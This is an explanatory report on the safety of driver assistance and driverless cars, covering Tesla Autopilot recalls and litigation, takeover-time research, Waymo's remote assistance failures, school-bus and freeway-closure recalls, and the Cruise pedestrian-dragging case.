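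The agency also found that when a driver turned the wheel, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other makers' systems that the agency tested paused when the driver steered and resumed afterwards. The review included 111 crashes in which drivers appeared to have cancelled Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 that investigators studied closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

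A restriction by road type would have prevented only some of these crashes. It would have applied in Warrenton, Virginia, where a Tesla hit a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway with cross traffic in July 2023, more than seven years after Williston. But a police car stopped on a motorway is on the kind of road the manual recommends, and there the main protection is the driver's attention. The board's second recommendation therefore matters as much as its first.

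Tesla recalled about 2.03 million US cars in December 2023 and updated their software remotely. It did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The update made visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off. It also added attention checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and it could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, Teslarati reported. Drivers could still use Autosteer on roads it was not intended for.

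In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the Autopilot recall remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it, so that part was not much stronger than a limit in the manual. Twenty crashes in a fleet of two million can't show whether the update reduced the crash rate, because that also depends on how far people drove with Autopilot before and after it.

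### Tesla's defence and the Benavides verdict

Tesla says that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are driver assistance systems, that the driver must always be ready to act, and that the car tells drivers so. It also argues that drivers have fewer crashes with the system than without it. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use and one per 993,000 miles without it. If that difference were due to Autopilot, restricting it could lead to more deaths.

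The main objection is that the two groups of miles were driven on different roads. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on the same roads in the same weather.

The crash counts are also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data about crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing airbag crashes in one fleet with all police-reported crashes in another would make the first look more than five times safer even if the two were equally safe. Tesla can also look worse than other carmakers, because most of them rely on customers to report crashes and may hear of fewer. The agency therefore looked at more than crash rates and examined whether attentive drivers could have avoided individual crashes.

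In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee had driven a Model S with Autopilot through an intersection at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone. He killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

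Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which the company said overrode Autopilot, and he wasn't looking at the road. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla called it contrary to "basic Florida tort law, the Due Process Clause, and common sense" (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

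The case is now before a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence that the Autopilot name misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). McGee was reckless, but the jury could still hold Tesla partly responsible for a design that made such recklessness more likely.

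### Cameras and open investigations in 2026

Since 2024, Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. A camera is closer to what the board asked for than a steering wheel sensor, because it can detect a driver looking at a phone. But according to Tesla's manual, camera monitoring does not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Digital Trends reported that in July 2026 someone in British Columbia filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 km/h, with two children in the car. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, so carmakers don't have to show how many inattentive drivers their cameras miss.

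Most of the newer federal investigations concern Full Self-Driving. In March 2026, NHTSA moved an inquiry covering about 3.2 million vehicles to the stage that typically precedes a recall, CNA reported in *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The move followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is examining whether the software recognises when glare, dust or similar conditions impair its cameras, and whether it warns the driver. This problem is more basic than the one at Williston, because a car can't enforce a visibility limit if it doesn't detect that visibility is poor.

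Another investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million vehicles and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted Chinese news agency report, gives an initial total of 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Full Self-Driving is meant to be used at junctions, so restricting it by road type would not help.

The agency has also opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into individual crashes involving Teslas and driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One of the latest concerns a car that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June and killed a 76-year-old woman. In October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had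 been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active.

### When the driver may look away

UN Regulation 157 covers *conditional automation* (SAE Level 3), in which the driver may stop watching the road while the system is on, and the car must request a takeover when it needs one. The original 2020 version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The regulation therefore includes in its technical requirements the limit that Tesla put in its manual.

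The driver must still be available. She must stay in her seat with the belt fastened, and the car must regularly detect signs that she is awake, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If the car has not detected at least two such signs within 30 seconds, it warns her. If she does not respond within another 15 seconds, it must ask her to take over.

The car's request for the driver to take over is called a *transition demand*. For a foreseeable event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop safely before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unforeseen event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The demand becomes more insistent within four seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime.

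If the driver has not taken over, the fallback, which the regulation calls a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, may begin ten seconds after the demand at the earliest. A severe failure is an exception, in which case it may begin at once. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the distances are:

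Ten seconds of waiting: 36.1 × 10 ≈ 361 metres

Braking to a stop: 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

The car therefore travels about 520 metres after the demand if the driver never responds, and further if it brakes more gently. A hazard may appear much closer than that, so the regulation also requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre by itself when a collision is imminent.

The Williston driver had almost the same ten seconds and a similar distance, about 345 metres, but nothing alerted him. The ability to issue a transition demand would not have saved him on its own, because the car never detected the truck. Conditional automation relieves the driver of watching for problems, so the manufacturer has to build a car that detects them reliably.

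### How long a takeover takes

Most drivers can touch the controls within ten seconds. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. Researchers usually stop timing at the first braking or steering input, when the driver may not yet have understood the traffic.

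In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues interrupted drivers who were using a tablet and gave them five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. A short reaction time can therefore mean that the driver had no time to look around.

Drivers who aren't in a hurry can take much longer to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive an automated car in a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes while reading, and asked them to take control in situations that weren't urgent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should plan for this whole range, not just for the average driver.

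Under Regulation 157, a car travelling at 70 mph could stop about 18 seconds after the demand, before the slowest of those drivers had taken over. It might then be standing in a motorway lane, although, unlike a driverless taxi, it would have someone in the driving seat who could move it. Hart objected to this kind of fallback in his statement on Williston, because stopping in a traffic lane on a fast road greatly increases the risk of a serious collision.

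## Waymo's remote assistance: a vehicle that stops and asks

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote staff to answer queries that its driverless cars send over a data link when the software can't interpret a scene clearly. Waymo classes its system as SAE Level 4, meaning the car handles all of the driving within a defined area, including its own failures, and can stop safely without help.

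### From question to answer

Engineers call this *remote assistance*. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. In Waymo's reply, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish. A Waymo agent answers one question, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next one from any car.

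When the car's software detects an ambiguous scene, it sends a request for help, sometimes even though the car could proceed without it. The system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean. Others need a suggested path around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car in the meantime, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of questions before the agent answers. If an answer arrives in time, the software can follow it, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

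The agent's role therefore varies with the question. The car does not need the agent's answer if it can resolve the matter alone. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car requesting confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent has dealt with the request. The agent is then in the loop, and the car stays where it is if no answer comes. Nobody is on the loop in either case, because agents do not watch the cars and cannot intervene without a request, so no one is alerted to a problem that the software does not detect.

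In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. It has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

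The difference matters for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 mph, a car travels nearly 5 metres in that time. An agent who confirms that a traffic light is dark doesn't need to respond as quickly, because the car does any sudden braking itself.

### What the companies would not tell Markey

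Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Roughly half are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad. A specialised team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

Markey's office criticises the overseas centres because their delays are longer and their agents need only a driving licence from the country where they work. The licence is a reasonable concern, since traffic rules differ between countries, although Waymo says it trains these agents in the road rules where its cars drive. The extra tenth of a second of delay is less worrying because an answer takes several seconds anyway.

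All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo also withheld its incident logs, internal procedures and ratio of operators to vehicles, which it called trade secrets. It argued that little can be learned about its cars from the raw number of requests, because the cars resolve most questions themselves. May Mobility, a smaller operator, said that companies measure remote assistance differently and that its figures could be misleading.

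These are fair objections to using the request rate to score a car's autonomy. But outsiders also need that rate to judge whether 70 agents are enough for 3,000 cars, because the ratio of about 43 cars per agent doesn't show how often each car needs help. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how often agents prevent a mistake and how often they confirm what the car would have done anyway.

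Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. He also plans a bill that would set standards for agents' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop because the road had no median. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

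Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus while the request was open. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The first two of the four steps in a rescue worked. The software detected that it needed help, and a person received the question while the car was standing still. The third step failed because the agent misjudged the scene. The fourth step worked as designed, so the car acted on the wrong answer.

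Waymo's cars can reject bad advice from a remote agent, but this protection is weakest when a car has requested help because it can't classify what is in front of it. A car can refuse a path through a cyclist it has detected, but it has little basis for overruling an agent who says a bus's signals are off if its software can't determine whether they are on. Waymo could reduce the risk by requiring a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that may be a school bus, though this would make some stops longer.

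The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" could answer either. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which might encourage hurried answers. There is no public evidence that either factor affected this answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No" or describe the images the agent had. Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so the lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation, and the case is poor evidence against the overseas centres in particular.

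### The earlier software recall

Waymo's cars had already been passing stopped school buses for a different reason. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after media reports that one of the cars had driven around a stopped bus near students getting off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, describes the fault behind a series of such incidents.

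Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The cars could make this error without a remote agent's involvement. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the error, and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

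By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to the company. Waymo declined. The district's police chief told CNN that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment (Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). Waymo believed a software update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

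In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency also wants to know what caused these later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every incident leads to a citation.

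The inquiry could find that the correction worked and the violations continued for other reasons. A change to how cars yield to priority vehicles would not have prevented the agent's mistake in January. NHTSA therefore needs to know, for each later incident, whether the car requested help and how the agent responded.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the affected area. Waymo had planned for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

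Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at noon and reports no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at junctions while waiting. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

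Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which is two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports this as more than 1,500 robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved cars in 62 cases, and emergency workers moved them in two.

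The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that more units could get through. An ambulance sent at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building, and a dispatcher who had called Waymo at 5:43 pm was still on hold ten minutes later.

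The cars and the emergency services were waiting on different lines, and both lines were overloaded. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline had shown signs of this weakness in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during an emergency and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

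SFMTA is careful about how much it blames on Waymo. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. The city recorded 42 incidents involving such cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks it missed many more because staff were busy with the emergency. The 40-minute ambulance delay is better evidence than these totals because the city can link it to a particular car.

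Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because the software made the cars wait. Waymo says its cars pull over if they lose a stable connection to remote assistance. Waymo said the connection worked that afternoon, but the answers were slow.

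In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law scholar Bryant Walker Smith asks whether a pause in an active traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a system that stops where a human driver would not, and waits there for advice, might belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4. The classification affects what regulators can expect. If waiting in a junction doesn't count as a safe stop, Waymo has to give the car a better fallback for when advice arrives late.

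### Why 70 agents can be plenty and far too few

Waymo doesn't publish its request rates, so the rates here are invented. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request per hour and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer each one.

3,000 × 30 seconds = 90,000 seconds of work per hour

90,000 ÷ 3,600 = 25 agents busy on average

If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, their requests will be spread out over time. The number of busy agents would usually stay within about ten of the average, so a team of 70 would almost never run out of free agents. A manager who saw months of such data could reasonably conclude that 70 agents were more than enough.

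Now suppose that a blackout affects the whole fleet and each car asks six times per hour.

18,000 requests × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 = 150 agents needed

70 agents × 120 answers per hour = 8,400 answers

18,000 − 8,400 = 9,600 more requests in the queue per hour

The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting at one junction can't reach the next and send another request. If every car waits for its answer, the queue levels off when the cars still driving send 8,400 requests per hour. At six requests per car per hour, that is 1,400 cars. The other 1,600 are stopped, and each request takes more than 11 minutes to be answered.

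The months of data showing few requests for assistance were accurate, but they came from days when the cars' requests were independent of each other. In a blackout, the requests have the same cause, so the usual spare capacity disappears in every part of the fleet that the blackout affects. The blackout as a whole was an unanticipated input, even though the documented scenario covered each dark traffic signal.

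The real event was smaller than the example, and the number of agents may not fully explain it. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, the work would have taken about 58 hours in total, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. Either the requests arrived in a very short period, they took longer than 30 seconds each, too few agents held the right certificate, or the cars sent more requests than there were crossings. Smith raises another possibility, based on problems he has seen across the industry, that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

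### More staff, fewer questions or fewer cars

Hiring enough people for the worst day is the simplest remedy and probably the most wasteful. In the example, 150 agents could handle the blackout, but 125 of them would have nothing to do in a normal hour. Calling in extra staff when needed costs less, but they have to arrive before the cars block each other. Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it can add agents as demand rises and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added.

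Waymo has also reduced the number of requests its cars send. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets the cars cross dark signals with fewer requests. In the example, a cut from six requests per hour to two would reduce the number of agents needed to 50. The risk of sending fewer requests depends on how often agents' answers corrected the cars, which is one of the figures Waymo refused to give Markey.

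Marking a region also lets hundreds of cars use one person's answer, such as that the power is out. This works for conditions the cars share, but not for whether a particular junction is clear. The wrong answer in Austin sent one car past one bus, whereas a wrong regional setting would affect every car in the area. A company should therefore have a second person check each regional setting, which is practical because there are so few of them.

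Grouping would also help with cars that are already stuck. During the outage, some Waymo cars blocked others. An agent who sees only one blocked car may send it an answer it can't use. Seeing the whole jam would let the agent release the car at the front first.

The case for withdrawing cars early is strongest when a company can't tell how long an emergency will last. In the example, 1,600 cars end up stopped in traffic. If the company parks the same 1,600 at the kerb as the surge begins, the remaining 1,400 send about as many requests as 70 agents can answer. It would need to park a few more to leave some slack, but it would lose almost no service, because the parked cars would not have been moving anyway.

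The timing of a suspension matters because cars returning to a depot also have to cross dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, when the withdrawal was already under way. The company has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it act sooner. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Because this kind of rule responds to workload, it also works when a surge has a cause nobody anticipated.

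The city sends companies "avoid the area" messages about emergencies, and had sent two before a dispatcher called about the car blocking the fire crew. At the March hearing, the emergency management and fire departments recommended connecting these messages directly to Waymo's software to keep cars away from emergencies, but the company's representative would not commit to it.

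## Driverless cars that did not recognise they were outside their limits

Waymo's remote agents can help a car only if its software detects a problem and sends a request. In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into floodwater and closed freeway lanes, and one entered a junction where a police officer had told it to stop. Unlike Teslas, these cars had no driver who might have noticed the problem. Waymo reported these failures to NHTSA as safety defects, and its filings give some idea of what the software had detected before each car drove on.

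### Measuring the limits while driving

A car can enforce a limit of its operational design domain only if engineers turn that limit into something the car can measure. Location is easy, because the car can compare its position with a map. A limit such as "no heavy rain" needs a number, such as a rainfall rate or the distance at which the sensors must still detect a pedestrian.

Engineers then decide what happens as the measurement approaches the limit. The car might first slow down or leave a larger gap. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the limit, an international standard calls for a fallback or a handover to a user who is ready to drive. SAE's rules allow a car to continue briefly outside its domain if conditions change quickly, for example when something obscures the lane lines.

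Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, express such thresholds as a formula. They use it to choose a car's hardware, but a monitor could make a similar comparison on the road. Each sensor gets a score from 0 to 1 for what it contributes, and bad conditions lower the score. For a car with a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, a simplified version is:

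Sensing score = 1 − (1 − camera) × (1 − lidar)

Take invented scores of 0.7 for the camera and 0.8 for the lidar, and suppose that heavy rain halves both:

Dry weather: 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94

Heavy rain: 1 − 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.61

If normal driving requires a score of 0.8 and slow driving 0.5, the car may continue through the rain at reduced speed. Below 0.5, it should only come to a safe stop. The weakest required function sets the overall score, so good sensors cannot compensate for weak brakes. Ferreira and Fallahi also check each direction separately, since a car with a good total may still have poor coverage on one side.

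A car can detect that it is outside its limits only if it measures the right thing. A rain sensor measures what is falling now, but the water on the road may come from a storm that ended an hour ago, and its surface can look much the same at 5 centimetres deep as at 50. A closed lane is even harder to detect, because the car's software has to interpret a row of cones. If it fails, the monitor receives the same data as on an open road, so nothing triggers an alarm. Cars can therefore drive into conditions that the company's documentation excludes.

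Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest a warning when a system reaches the edge of its domain, but concede that the edge may be hard to detect. As an alternative, they propose a safety margin. A margin suits quantities such as rainfall, because a company can design its cars for heavier rain than it lets them drive in, but it helps little with conditions that don't vary by degree, such as whether a lane is open or closed.

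Testing may not find the gap either. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires most manufacturers to certify at least 50,000 miles of automated driving throughout the intended domain before it grants a permit to run a driverless service. If a car meets a closure it can't recognise once in every million miles on average, the chance of meeting one in 50,000 miles is about 5%. A fleet of several thousand cars in service will meet such closures regularly.

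### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo describes this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), where it says that its cars may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

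The car's software had classified the water as potentially impassable, which was a good reason to stop and send a remote agent the picture, even at the risk of blocking traffic. Instead, the car mistakenly kept going. Waymo does not explain why in its filing. One possible reason is that most water on a road is harmless, so a car that stopped for all of it would often block fast traffic.

The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The company told Transport Topics that it was also working on further software safeguards. The restriction relies on forecasts and maps to identify a dangerous road before any car gets there, so it can fail when the forecast is wrong. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering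 flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, which suggests that the April restriction had not been enough.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

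NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, gives two causes. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway, and in some cases it may have done both. The software has no basis for requesting help with a zone it has not recognised. It does have one when it recognises the zone but prioritises another hazard, though at freeway speed the car may enter the zone before an agent can answer.

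The closures in Phoenix were planned, so Waymo could have blocked those ramps on its maps, without relying on a request from the car, if it had received the schedule and kept it up to date. Passengers may also recognise what the software has missed. Elliot Slade, who was riding through a construction zone in San Francisco in May, told CBS News that he noticed the signs and lights while the car sped up. Police chased the car until it left the freeway.

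The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also made remote agents better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, the cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Those entries presumably include three cars that drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars weave across all lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. The officers were making room to clear debris. Several had to block the car with their vehicles to keep it back, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass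 CHP traffic break*.

A traffic break has no cones and closes no lane permanently, so it would not appear on a map of closures. But the patrol cars were in plain view with their lights on. Even if the software could not interpret the manoeuvre, detecting police vehicles moving across its path would have been enough to make the car hold back and request human help.

Waymo then restricted its cars again to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three days later, on 9 November, three cars drove through sections that crews had marked off with cones. Waymo says that none of the eleven entries into closed sections since October caused a collision or injury. The new restriction was evidently too narrow or relied on incomplete information about closures.

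On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, for both testing and passenger rides. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, even after the corrections that followed the May incidents. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The company still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. In late November 2026, the ban and the suspension were both in force, with no end date. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

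Waymo's closed-lane recall, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company attributes the cars' entry into closed lanes to unusual circumstances and is still working on a remedy. Until the remedy is ready, the only protection is to keep the cars off freeways.

### An officer hidden by traffic

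Waymo filed another recall that day, over a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove in and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* concludes that the software kept no memory of the gesture once the officer was out of view.

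This car had the most information of the group. It had recognised the officer, interpreted the signal correctly and followed it. Engineers had planned for hand signals and for objects that block the view, but apparently not for a blocked view just after a signal. A remote agent would have had the same obstructed view, so asking one might have added little. The car only needed to keep following the signal until the officer waved it on, and to ask for help if that took too long.

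Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Meanwhile, its cars kept encountering officers at junctions. A temporary rule that cars request help whenever an officer disappeared from view would have been cruder than the final correction, but it might have been ready sooner.

### When the fallback causes the harm

A driverless car's fallback, which is usually meant to stop the car safely when it fails to recognise a problem, made an accident worse in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her 20 feet, according to Quartz's *A Waymo driverless car didn't see the person on a bike*.

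Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The engineering company Exponent analysed the car's data for the report. The car braked hard but could not avoid the woman, and it stopped with her underneath. Its software registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after that type of collision, so it moved off again, at up to about 7 mph. One of its side cameras still had her legs in view, but the software neither classified them as part of a person nor tracked them.

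Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. The rule works only if the software has identified the impact correctly and nobody is under the car. The designers had not written a check that detected the woman under this one. The car had registered a collision, which was a reason to request human help. If it had stayed where it was until a person looked at the camera images, that person might have spotted her.

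Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. That response also rests on assumptions. Brettin and colleagues note that a minimal risk manoeuvre is only meant to produce a safe result, and that a car has to analyse its surroundings to choose one that reduces the risk. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged braking this way unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

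A related problem can arise when a remote operator guides a driverless car through a construction site that the car can't handle alone. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer stop the car safely, and the car's software is outside the conditions it was designed for. The operator and the car then have no reliable fallback, although each has one in normal use.

In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The scene was easier to interpret than the one in San Francisco, because the child had walked to the kerb with minor injuries. But this time a person was involved before the car moved again, which is the right order.

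California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023, and the company never got them back. The DMV said that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had played regulators a video of the accident without mentioning the dragging, and that connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing that part. A regulator depends on the company for information about an accident, much as a remote agent depends on the car.

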